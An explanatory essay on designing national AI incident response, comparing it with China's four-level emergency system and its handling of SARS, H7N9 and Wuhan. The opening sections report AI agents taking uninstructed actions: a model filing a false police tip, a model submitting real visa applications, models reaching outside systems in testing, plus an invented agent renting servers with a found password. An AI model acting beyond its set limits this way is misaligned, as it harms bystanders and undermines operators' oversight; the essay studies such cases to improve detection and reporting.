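# National AI incident response and the lessons of tiered emergency management

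## What a tiered emergency plan does, and why AI incidents might need one

A tiered emergency plan sorts events by seriousness and sets out in advance who leads the response at each level, what powers they have and what deadlines apply. Many countries handle floods, epidemics and industrial accidents this way. For example, a county deals with a single burst riverbank on its own, but the national government steps in when a flood threatens several provinces. Governments have only begun to write similar plans for AI, although the mistakes of AI systems already affect people who never chose to use them.

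A small case from 2026 illustrates most of the problems such a plan would have to solve. On the night of July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the US company Anthropic, was carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the Philadelphia police's page on unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. No detective had seen the tip because it had gone to spam.

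The case raises the question of who should have noticed in July, the company that ran the model or the police, who had the tip but could not tell that a machine had written it. It also raises the questions of whom Anthropic had to tell on September 28, how soon, and who decides what happens next, including whether the company may keep running tasks of that kind. Anthropic largely settled these matters itself. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company judged this and similar cases to have had minimal real-world impact, briefed the White House, and notified each government agency involved. That judgement may well have been right, but a tiered plan would give part of it to someone outside the company and set rules in advance for how the company must make the rest.

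### What counts as an AI incident

From here on, an AI incident means an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or breaches a safety limit. Some definitions are narrower. The working definition in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has caused harm. A plan triggered only by harm starts late, because an AI system can breach a safety limit well before it harms anyone.

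In an accident, the system fails at its task, as when a model that helps to run a power grid misreads demand and cuts off a district. In misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state running cyberattacks through several accounts with an AI provider. In a loss of control, the system does something that nobody asked for and that its operator meant to rule out. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which Anthropic had set a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

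US agencies now formally call such an event a control incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines the term as one or more AI agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. (The agencies write "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI.) An agent is an AI system that acts on its own towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

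A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or information, and a control incident by its source, an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another firm's network unprompted. But an agent that moves money without permission, or operates machinery it should have left alone, causes a control incident without hacking anything.

Real events do not always fit neatly into one category. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of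 AI incidents, attributes the event to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. On that reading it was an accident with a human cause, and the network needs fixing. But the models also went where their operator had not meant them to go, and on that reading the model needs fixing. The police tip is also hard to classify. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but they did not mention forms, so the tip breached a limit only if implicit limits count, as they do under the agencies' definition.

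A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The agencies' definition is slightly narrower because it requires a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of a control incident. Older industries have long collected reports of near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points to US nuclear and aviation rules that require operators to report certain malfunctions even when nobody is hurt, such as a turbine part failing and throwing debris out somewhere other than the exhaust. Hoefer wants the same for AI because many near misses together show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing, whereas an accident shows only a single failure.

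### The working parts of a plan

Tiered plans differ in detail, but most have seven parts, which an outbreak of cholera can illustrate.

1. Detection. A doctor recognises the disease in a patient.
2. Report. The hospital tells the county health office.
3. Grading. The office compares the facts with written thresholds, such as the number of cases and deaths, and assigns a response level: the grade that decides which authority leads and with what powers.
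4. Escalation. Cases appear in a second county. The plan names this in advance as a trigger, a condition that obliges someone to act, and the event moves up to the province.
5. Command. One named authority now gives the orders, moves staff and money, and speaks to the public.
6. Stand-down. When no new case has appeared for a set number of days, the authority ends the response and gives up its special powers.
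7. Review. Investigators work out what happened and where time was lost, and the government amends the plan.

NIST, NSA and CISA's advice to AI developers covers several of these. It has five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report), and its practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, preserving evidence, and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. The last of these is close to a stand-down rule. The advice is weaker on the middle of the list. The practices are voluntary, each developer sets its own severity scores, and the agencies name severity scoring as an area for future work. They ask companies to notify the government, but notification does not determine who takes command.

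Incident reporting tells an authority that an event has happened, while incident response is what the authority and the developer then do to contain it, warn people and repair the damage. The Future Society, an organisation that works on AI emergency preparedness, observes that California, New York and the European Union now require reports of AI incidents, but that no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Reports do not stop an ongoing incident, but they have some value because officials can study them for patterns.

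### Why plans grade events, and what grading costs

Tiered plans grade emergencies because national resources are scarce. Local authorities handle small events, while large ones draw on national money, laboratories and troops. If ministers had to deal with every broken dyke, they would have no time for the serious ones, and local crews who know the river would have to wait for orders. Without national help, a county would have to fight an epidemic with only its own budget. The grade also determines in advance who is in command, which officials would otherwise argue about during the first days of a crisis.

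Some triggers depend on the type of event and others on numerical thresholds. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The EU's rules on digital failures in finance use thresholds such as an outage that lasts more than 24 hours or affects more than 100,000 clients.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to combine both approaches for AI. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an event to international coordination, send out an alert, or discard it. Three kinds of event escalate immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the developer's loss of control over a system.

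They then ran ten cases through the criteria, which classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The scheme worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that builds up from small pieces. At the peak of one episode, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour. No single image would have reached the threshold, so the scheme caught the episode only through a rule that groups related events. One of the three discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Gomez and colleagues themselves list as a near miss. Ten cases, some of them constructed variants, cannot establish an error rate, but they suggest that sensible-looking thresholds will drop events their designers would have wanted to catch.

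Gomez and colleagues trace these gaps to the definitions and data behind the thresholds. A trigger can fire only if the definitions cover the event and somebody holds the data that the trigger refers to. Designers of national cyber plans have faced the same problem. According to guidance on the Cyber Policy Portal, uniform and consistent reporting is critical to any system for classifying cyber incidents.

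Grading an event depends on someone first reporting it honestly. An understated report produces a low grade, which leaves the event with the people who understated it. A tiered plan can therefore keep a bad report from reaching the officials best placed to recognize that it is wrong.

### Three delays

It helps to measure three kinds of delay separately. Detection delay runs from the start of an event to its discovery by the first party required to report it. Notification delay runs from that discovery to the report to the authority or the people affected. Response delay runs from the report to effective action.

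Public health already has a target for these intervals, called 7-1-7. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the health authority, and seven more to complete a list of early measures, such as sending investigators and confirming the cause in a laboratory.

Take an invented AI case. On March 3 an agent that a developer is testing overnight finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to rent servers from an outside firm. On March 19 an engineer reading old logs notices, which makes the detection delay 16 days. Managers and lawyers confer, and on March 23 the company informs the national authority and the server firm, a notification delay of four days. On March 25 the firm cancels the password and shuts the servers down, a response delay of two days. The agent had its servers for 22 days. By the public health yardstick the response was quick and the two earlier steps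 were too slow, and even an authority that acted within the minute would have saved only two days of the 22. (In the police tip the detection delay was 72 days and the notification delay nine.)

The medical definition of detection needs changing for AI. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) dates detection from the first record of an event "by any source or in any system". A developer's logs may record an agent's every action as it happens, so by that rule the company would have detected the March incident on March 3. For AI, the date of detection must be when a person recognises that the record shows an incident, or when a monitor flags it to a person.

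Bochner and colleagues applied the target to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median times were six days to detect an event, less than a day to report it and eight days to complete the early measures. Only 11 of the 41 events met all three parts of the target. A later study of Liberia, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, found a similar pattern. Health workers reported 131 of 134 events within a day of detecting them, but only 58 met the whole target.

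On these figures notification looks like the easy step. I would be a mistake to lean on that.

Officials in the five countries chose which events to study partly by whether they had the data, so the study was unlikely to include outbreaks that clinics had kept quiet. Obstacles to notification were most common between the clinic and the national government, with 14 of the 32 that officials named occurring at the municipal, district or provincial level.

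### The developer as first reporter

In a national AI incident plan, the AI developer is in the position that a hospital, mine or local government holds in older emergency plans. It is usually the first that can know about an incident. It holds the evidence and can often act before any official arrives, by stopping an agent much as a hospital isolates a patient. It also has reasons to hesitate. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

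However, a business that builds a product on someone else's model may notice an incident before the developer does, as may the victim, which is why NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to open a channel for outside reports. In other cases nobody sees the whole event. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model help someone towards a weapon but never learn what that person did afterwards. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on these problems in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

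Even when the developer clearly knows first, the analogy has weak points. Officials usually have days to respond to an outbreak, but an agent can do its damage in minutes, before anyone has read the report. A mine is in a county whose government knows it is responsible, whereas a model can run in many data centres at once and has no obvious local authority. Health inspectors can take their own samples, while investigators of an AI incident depend on logs and models that a private company owns. An AI incident may also harm people in one country when only another country's government has power over the developer.

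## China's four-level emergency plan system

In China, the local government is responsible for handling an emergency. As the emergency grows, command moves up from the county to the city, the province and finally the central government. One set of rules covers landslides, factory explosions, epidemics and riots. Officials wrote these rules after an epidemic showed the harm caused by late reporting.

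### One plan, three systems

SARS, a viral pneumonia, infected more than 5,000 people in China from late 2002 and killed close to 350, according to the disaster sociologist Lim. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, Yang (2026) lists delayed reporting and bureaucratic opacity among the weaknesses the epidemic exposed. Officials began drafting an emergency law in May 2003, before they had contained the disease. They studied the laws of more than ten other countries, including the US, Russia and Japan, according to Hainan University's guide to the law, *《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》宣传要点*.

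The reform became known as "one plan, three systems" (*yi an san zhi*). The three systems are institutions, mechanisms and laws. *中国应急管理的演化历程与当前趋势* (Tong, 2018), a short history of the reforms, describes how the government built these parts, starting with the plan and finishing with the laws.

Each level of government in China writes an overall plan, departmental plans, plans for particular kinds of disaster and plans for big public events, while companies and neighbourhoods write their own. Tong complains that these documents, supposedly millions, all had "one face" because lower levels copied higher ones. When freezing rain and snow hit southern China in early 2008, none of the southern provinces had a plan for snow.

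Institutions are the standing arrangements for who answers to whom. Tong reconstructs the reasoning behind them. Leadership has to be unified because only the head of a government can command all its departments. That person is busy, so an office close to them coordinates. Neither understands every hazard, so specialised departments manage each kind. The local government acts first because every disaster happens in a particular place. In 2018 the central government merged functions from 13 of its bodies into a Ministry of Emergency Management, which handles natural disasters and accidents but leaves epidemics to the health authorities.

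Mechanisms are the working procedures that determine, for example, who watches for danger, who passes on information and which department supports which. The laws give all of this legal force and set rewards and penalties.

China's central government announced its first national emergency plan in January 2006. In August 2007, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the parliament's yearly sessions, passed the main law, the *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007). By 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, wanted the law rewritten. Its note to legislators, *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明* (2021), gave six reasons, including that inadequate rules on reporting and publishing information had made communication up and down the hierarchy slower and less accurate. The committee adopted the revised law on June 28, 2024, after two drafts,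 and it took effect that November. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) shows both drafts alongside the final text.

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025 (Xinhua, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*). The plan puts Party committees in command alongside governments at every level.

### Four kinds of emergency and four phases

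Natural disasters include floods, earthquakes and forest fires. Accidents include mine explosions, nuclear accidents and breaches of computer networks and data. Public health events are epidemics, mass poisonings and failures of food or drug safety. Public security incidents include terrorism, riots and some financial shocks. Each kind has a lead body in Beijing. The Cyberspace Administration, for instance, coordinates the response to major cybersecurity incidents. The 2025 plan mentions AI once, in a list of things to monitor.

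The law divides the work into four phases. In the first, prevention and preparedness, counties register and inspect dangerous sites, while mines and chemical plants write their own plans and look for hazards. In the second, monitoring and early warning, authorities collect information about possible emergencies and alert people. The third is response and rescue. The fourth, recovery and reconstruction, includes repairs, compensation and the inquiry into what went wrong. Governments have tended to focus on the third phase. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) summarises a State Council plan that aims to shift effort towards prevention.

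Officials grade an event by the harm it does to society and how far its effects reach. The official English terms for the four grades are "especially serious, serious, relatively serious and common". Public security incidents have separate grading rules. The State Council or a department it names sets the thresholds for all other events. For accidents, these thresholds depend largely on casualties.

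China's health thresholds require more evidence to give the top grade to an unknown disease than to a known dangerous one. Under the *国家突发公共卫生事件应急预案* (2006), the national plan for public health emergencies, the loss of a highly virulent germ strain receives the top grade even if no one has fallen ill. So do SARS cases that show signs of spreading. A cluster of illness with no known cause qualifies only once it has reached several provinces and is still spreading. Anyone writing thresholds for AI incidents would face the same difficulty, because many of those incidents will be the first of their kind.

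### Warnings before the event, response levels after it

China uses two further four-level scales, which newspapers often confuse. One is the warning level, which rates a threat that has not yet arrived by how urgent it is, how it is developing and how much damage it could do. Red is the highest level, followed by orange, yellow and blue. Local governments at county level and above issue the warnings or authorise another body to do so.

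When a blue or yellow warning is issued, the local government must activate its plan, collect reports and tell the public how to stay safe. If the warning is orange or red, it may also put rescue teams on standby, evacuate people and close places at risk. The 2025 plan recommends using gongs, whistles and knocking on doors to reach people whom phone alerts may miss. The government that issued the warning must lift it once the danger has passed.

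A response level applies when an event has happened or when officials judge that it is about to. The 2007 law had colour-coded warnings but no general scale of response levels. The revised law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024, in Chinese), added a scale from Level I, the highest, to Level IV. *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (Gong, 2025), an explainer for the state broadcaster CGTN, matches these levels to the four grades of event, as does the table below.

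| Response level and grade | Who declares the response | Who leads | What moves command higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV, common | County government | County | The event crosses into another county, or the county cannot cope |
| III, relatively serious | City government | City | The event crosses into another city's area, or the city cannot cope |
| II, serious | Provincial government | Province | The event crosses provincial borders, or the province cannot cope |
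| I, especially serious | Provincial government, or a national command | Province in principle, under decisions taken in Beijing; a national command when necessary | Ordinary emergency powers fail, and Beijing considers a state of emergency |

The match is looser than it appears in the table. Under the 2025 plan, officials' first judgement of an event's grade determines who commands the response. Separate plans for each kind of disaster set the exact triggers for national response levels, and local governments are to define their own levels. So the same flood can in principle put a county on its highest level and the province on a low one.

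The level also determines how senior the person in charge must be within the central government. Under the State Council's 2006 natural disaster relief plan (*国家自然灾害救助应急预案*), the head of the national disaster committee led the response at the top level and a deputy led it at the second.

### A dam failure, from the county to the State Council

Suppose forecasters expect three days of heavy rain over a hilly county. On Monday the county government issues a yellow warning and informs the city government above it. On Tuesday the forecast worsens, so the county raises the warning to orange and moves people out of the lowest villages.

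At 2 a.m. on Wednesday, the company that runs a small reservoir finds water coming through the dam. It has to act at once to limit the damage, and it has to report truthfully to the local authorities. At 3 a.m. the dam gives way. The county government declares a response and must state its level, expected length and planned measures. It must also report to the city "without delay".

The deadline for reporting an emergency is not entirely clear. China Daily's *Emergency response guidelines announced* (2006) reported that the first national plan set a limit of four hours for major emergencies to reach the State Council. The 2006 relief plan gave the responsible ministry two hours from receiving the news. The published text of the 2025 plan says only "immediately", so any fixed deadline has to come from the rules for a particular kind of emergency. A duty to report immediately is stricter on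 paper than a four-hour limit, but it is harder to show that somebody has broken it.

County officials do not yet know how many people are missing, and might prefer to count them before calling the event serious. The 2025 plan requires them to report immediately any event that may become serious or especially serious, whatever its current grade. This is one of the better ideas in the system, because it separates the duty to report from the grade, so officials cannot use a low grade, mistaken or not, as a reason not to report.

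By dawn the flood has reached a second county in the same city, so the city government takes command. Any government in charge may raise its own response level as the situation changes, and under the plan they should do so decisively for rare, extreme events. A county that cannot control the damage must report upwards, and the higher government then takes over. Later that day the flood crosses into a neighbouring city, and the province takes charge.

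When a province first assesses an event as especially serious, it reports to the State Council, which decides on the response under the premier's leadership. The central government may send a work team to guide the province or set up a national command. A national command can move rescue teams and supplies between regions. It also decides on the province's requests, passing the most important ones to the central leadership.

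The government in command has broad powers to seal off areas, restrict movement and halt production. It can also requisition vehicles and equipment, with compensation, and require companies and individuals to hand over information it needs for the rescue. Its measures must be in proportion to the harm, and where several would work, it must choose the one that best protects people's rights. If these measures fail, the NPC Standing Committee or the State Council can decide on a state of emergency, which allows extraordinary measures. The authorities should normally hold their first press conference within 24 hours.

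Once the flood is under control, the authority that declared the response ends it, under the plan's principle of "whoever starts it ends it". That authority announces the end of the response, stops using the emergency powers and closes the command post at the scene. The disaster's grade also determines who runs the inquiry that follows. Xinhua's *国务院办公厅印发《自然灾害调查评估暂行办法》* (2025) describes rules from August 2025 that assign especially serious natural disasters to a central team and serious ones to the province. With the State Council's approval, a central department can take over a serious case if the public doubts the cause or the death toll, if the structures involved may have been badly built, or if officials may have neglected their duties. A province that gave a false death toll could therefore lose control of the inquiry into its own conduct.

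### The rules on upward reporting

Chinese officials use set terms for four reporting failures: *chibao* (late), *huangbao* (false), *manbao* (concealed) and *loubao* (omitted). The 2007 law already banned all four. The 2024 revision also forbids anyone to instruct others to report late, report falsely or conceal, or to obstruct another person's report (China Daily, *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies*, 2024). Before the revision, a mayor who told a hospital not to report could at least argue that the hospital had broken the rule. The revision also widens what ordinary people and organisations must report to include abnormal signs of a possible emergency, and so covers many near misses.

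The penalties have gaps. Officials who conceal an event, or pressure others to, face disciplinary sanctions only if the concealment had consequences, so an official who hides a near miss is not punished under this clause. Companies face fines of up to one million yuan for failing to prevent an emergency, leaving known hazards in place, neglecting equipment or being slow to organise a rescue, but not for failing to report. Penalties for a company that hides an accident have to come from other statutes. An AI plan that relied on a general law of this kind would have no penalty for developers who fail to report, though they are its most important first reporters.

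A county must normally report to the level directly above it. The 2007 law already let it bypass that level "when necessary", but didn't define when that was. In 2024 legislators added that local governments should also use direct online reporting or automatic reports where conditions permit. Tong gives the example of a national health platform that automatically raises an alarm when ambulance calls in one place reach a set number. When a tornado struck the city of Yancheng in June 2016, the platform alerted Beijing without anyone in Yancheng having to decide whether to report. The State Council's emergency office then telephoned the local governments before they knew the extent of the damage.

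The law's protections for people who report are more limited. Under the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024, English translation), anyone may complain about an official who neglects emergency duties, and the authority that receives the complaint must "keep confidential" the informant's details. The revision also limits the general ban on spreading false information about an emergency to people who spread it intentionally. That should help people who pass on a mistaken warning in good faith, though officials still decide what was intentional.

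According to Yang, the Public Health Emergency Response Law of September 2025 introduced immunity for reporting, and in February 2026 the disease control authorities announced rewards for the first person to report a major outbreak. Neither measure covers workers at dams or chemical plants, and the general law contains no immunity for reporting. Under the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (2025), the general law applies to health emergencies only where the health laws have no relevant provision.

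### Clear duty, and the trouble with blame

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) credits the system with defining responsibilities clearly and mobilising resources quickly. The dam example supports this, at least on paper, because some government is in charge at every hour of the night and the rules determine which one takes over next.

The government that must report an emergency is also the one its superiors will blame for it. Tong lists the grounds on which leaders must answer for emergencies under rules the central leadership issued in 2009. They include neglect of duty that leads to an especially serious accident, or to several serious ones in a short time. An official who reports the grade that brings troops and money therefore also risks being blamed. Tong writes that officials had blocked news to protect their image and sometimes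 acted against the people who pointed out problems instead of addressing the problems.

Direct reporting only partly solves this. Yang points out that local disease control centres answered in practice to their local governments rather than to a professional chain leading to Beijing. A doctor or engineer who can report online directly to the capital may still have a local boss who does not want the report filed.

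Removing the blame would have a drawback too. Tong credits strict accountability with making local leaders take emergencies seriously, and worried that they would lose interest once a specialist ministry took over. The 2024 revision attempts a compromise by requiring the authorities to weigh the cause of the event, the official's degree of fault and how well the official handled it when deciding on sanctions. This ought to favour officials who report a disaster promptly and manage it well, but whether it changes their behaviour depends on whether they trust it during an emergency.

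The pressure to conceal probably varies with the kind of emergency. Tong imagines two neighbouring counties in a rainstorm. One has quietly maintained its drains and suffers no damage, while the other has neglected them and floods. If the flooded county's leaders stay and fight the water, they win promotion over the leaders who prevented a flood, and their county gets the relief money. Officials therefore have good reason to report a flood. They have much less reason to report a mine explosion or a leak from a plant they were supposed to inspect, because they will first be asked why they allowed it. An AI developer whose own model has caused damage has a similar reason not to report it.

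## Epidemics in China: SARS, the direct reporting network and Wuhan

Officials are less likely to be blamed for a new virus than for a mine explosion, but early news of an epidemic can scare off travellers and investors or spoil a political meeting. It also arrives while doctors are still unsure what the disease is. China has handled such news differently in three outbreaks of new respiratory diseases. Officials withheld reports of SARS for months in 2003. The government then built a national network that let hospitals report straight to Beijing, and the country coped fairly well with a new bird flu in 2013. In Wuhan, at the end of 2019, the first cases were not reported through the network.

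### SARS, 2002–2003

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in mid-November 2002 in Foshan, a city in the southern province of Guangdong. Yanzhong Huang, a political scientist, reconstructs the following months in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Health workers in the province had noticed a strange disease by mid-December. A doctor in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, reported a case to the local health station, and the news seems to have reached the national government fairly quickly, because a Ministry of Health team arrived in the city on January 20. A week later, national and provincial experts delivered a report to the provincial health bureau.

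The report was top secret, and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. After an official read it, the bureau sent a bulletin to the province's hospitals, but most of the staff had already left for the Chinese New Year holiday. Because of the secrecy marking, Guangdong's health authorities could not discuss the disease with other provinces or warn neighboring Hong Kong.

Under the law, staying silent about an outbreak was safer than disclosing it. Any infectious disease was a state secret until the ministry announced it, so a doctor or journalist who disclosed it earlier risked punishment. A province could publicise an epidemic only with the ministry's authorisation. Because "atypical pneumonia", as doctors then called SARS, was not on the list of diseases under surveillance, local officials had no legal duty to report it.

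Residents of Guangzhou learned of a "deadly flu" from text messages on February 8. Three days later the province admitted to 305 cases, the city government announced that the illness was under control, and the newspapers began to cover it. The provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage on February 23, as the annual session of the National People's Congress approached.

Much the same then happened in Beijing. On March 2, the first known patient in northern China entered a military hospital in the city, where doctors had little information about the disease. City officials hid the scale of the outbreak from the public and the Party leadership for fear of disturbing the congress. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures from the ministry until mid-April. Premier Wen Jiabao's cabinet relied on a briefing from the ministry, which lacked those figures, when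 it declared on April 2 that SARS was under effective control.

According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, put the number of SARS cases in Beijing at 12 on April 3. On April 9 the vice-minister, Ma Xiaowei, raised it to 22 and added, "Today, the numbers I report are correct." The same day Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, said he knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals. Jiang had first emailed two television stations, which did not report the story, and *Time* magazine's website published it. Zeng Guang, who lectured the leadership on the epidemic that month, recalls in Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) that the experts knew Guangdong's true total but not Beijing's.

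On April 17 the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, warned officials against covering up cases. Each province had to report its daily count by noon the next day. The health minister and Beijing's mayor lost their posts on April 20. Inspectors searched the records of 26 provinces for unreported cases, and by the end of May the government had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. Local governments that had hesitated for months now sealed off villages and campuses. The last two patients left hospital on August 16.

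| Date | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2002 | First known patient falls ill in Foshan | |
| Mid-December | Health workers notice an unfamiliar disease | Detection: about one month |
| January 20, 2003 | Ministry experts reach Guangzhou | Notification to Beijing: up to five weeks |
| February 11 | Guangdong gives the public a case count | Notification to the public: about eight weeks |
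| April 17 | Top leaders demand full reporting and mobilise the country | Response: about 12 weeks from January 20 |

The longest delay came after the ministry knew, and ignorance was part of the reason. The secret January report did not mention that the disease seemed very contagious. On February 18 the chief virologist of the national disease control centre announced, after examining two samples, that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. Secrecy and rivalry prolonged the ignorance. Only the national centre could legally hold virus samples, so other government researchers went to Guangdong many times and came back with nothing.

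Huang also doubted that the dismissals had solved the problem. Officials had signed pledges that made them personally responsible for local cases. After April 17, when superiors demanded fewer cases, the reported number fell accordingly.

### A network to bypass the hierarchy

Until the mid-1980s, monthly disease figures went by post from the county to the city, then to the province and then to the ministry. This took 30 to 40 days, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Some areas later got computers, but the data still passed through every level.

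Early in 2004 the government replaced this relay with an online system. It cost 730 million yuan, about two thirds of it from local governments. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* reports that ten years later the system covered 98% of health facilities at county level and above and 94% of those in townships. A doctor who diagnosed a disease on the official list had to make sure the case was entered within a fixed time (24 hours, according to *Beyond pilotitis*). The local disease control centre checked the entry, but centres at every level, up to the national one (China CDC), could see it without waiting for local officials to pass it on.

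This works for a disease that already has a name. SARS had not had one, so the health ministry added a second channel for pneumonia of unknown cause. *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* lists the five criteria a patient had to meet:

- a fever of at least 38°C;
- signs of pneumonia on a chest image;
- a normal or low white blood cell count, or a low count of lymphocytes, early in the illness;
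- no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics;
- no other diagnosis that explained the illness.

Even when a case met the criteria, a committee of experts normally had to approve it before the doctor could report it. China therefore kept an extra step between the doctor and the network for new diseases, for which direct reporting mattered most.

The channel for listed diseases accordingly did much better than the one for unknown pneumonia. *Epidemiology of Imported Infectious Diseases, China, 2005–2016* describes a dramatic improvement in the completeness and timeliness of reporting for listed diseases after 2004. For unknown pneumonia, *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* cites a 2007 evaluation that found persistent underuse. In a 2015 survey of 43 health facilities, staff were willing to report, but few knew the system well, many misunderstood the procedure, and they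 did not follow the case definition.

### Bird flu in Shanghai, 2013

H7N9, a bird flu virus new to humans, tested these arrangements in 2013. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the first weeks in *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses*. A Shanghai hospital admitted the first patient on February 21, and two more followed. An emergency doctor noticed that a later patient was related to the first and alerted the head of the infection department at 1:10 a.m. on February 26. By 2:30 the hospital's managers were on the phone to the local disease control centre, and at 4 a.m. the centre's staff were taking samples.

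| Date, 2013 | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| February 21 | First patient enters hospital | |
| February 26, 1:10 a.m. | Doctor suspects a cluster | Detection: five days from admission |
| February 26, 2:30 a.m. | Hospital telephones the disease control centre | Notification: 80 minutes |
| March 31 | National health authority confirms a new flu virus | |
| April 2 | Shanghai declares a Level III response | Response: 35 days |

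Laboratories needed most of those 35 days to identify the virus. Shanghai declared a response just two days after the national authority confirmed it. Xiang, Havers and colleagues (2013) found in *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology, China* that most of that spring's cases reached the authorities through the channel for unknown pneumonia, although reports came disproportionately from provinces where people already knew of the virus.

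China passed this test, but it was easier than the later one in Wuhan because H7N9 rarely spread between people. The reporting channel worked partly because officials changed the rules during the outbreak. Reports had been inconsistent, so officials let doctors file cases without the committee's approval. Doctors then reported 1,118 cases in five weeks (more than 220 a week), compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years (about two a week). Laboratories and investigators could not keep up, so the authorities required the committee's approval again, and reporting fell.

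The committee had evidently blocked or discouraged many reports, and nobody had provided the staff to handle them once it stopped doing so. An authority that invites direct reports of AI near misses should expect a similar increase, mostly in harmless reports, and will be tempted to restore a filter.

### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

By 2019 China's preparations looked impressive. Yang notes that in July the national health authorities rehearsed their response to an imported coronavirus. Hubei, whose capital is Wuhan, held exercises for MERS, another coronavirus disease, before an international military sports competition. That spring Gao Fu, the director of China CDC, had said he was "very confident" China would not have another SARS.

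The first person probably caught the new virus in November 2019, according to *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*, and few people needed hospital treatment before mid-December. On December 26 an elderly couple with fever and cough saw Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital who had investigated suspected SARS patients in 2003. The couple's lung scans worried her, and she insisted on scanning their son, whose lungs looked the same (Li, Cui and Zhang, 2020, *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan*). She later explained that three members of one family were unlikely to fall ill together unless the disease was infectious.

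Her hospital reported the cases to the district disease control centre the next day. Other Wuhan hospitals reported to their local centres around the same time. Also on December 27, a company in Guangzhou identified a new coronavirus in a sample from Wuhan Central Hospital. The chronology below draws mainly on *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which comes from Yang's book on the outbreak.

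| Date | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 8, 2019 | First officially recorded patient develops symptoms | |
| December 26 | Zhang Jixian recognises a family cluster | Detection: 18 days |
| December 27 | Her hospital reports to the district centre | Notification to local authorities: one day |
| December 30 | Gao Fu learns of the outbreak from social media | Notification to Beijing: four days, outside the network |
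| December 31 | Wuhan announces 27 cases | |
| January 9, 2020 | National authorities announce a new coronavirus | |
| January 20 | Zhong Nanshan, a SARS specialist, confirms human-to-human spread on television | Notification to the public of the main danger: 25 days |
| January 21–22 | Hubei declares a Level II response | |
| January 23 | Wuhan closes its exits | Response: 24 days from December 30 |

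Zhang and colleagues put the delay in hospital reporting at 19 days in Wuhan, compared with five in Shanghai. This comparison is a little unfair to the Wuhan hospitals. Zhang and colleagues assume that the first patient was in hospital on December 8, but according to the official chronology that person only began to feel ill that day. Several of the first patients also went to different hospitals, so no single doctor could see a cluster.

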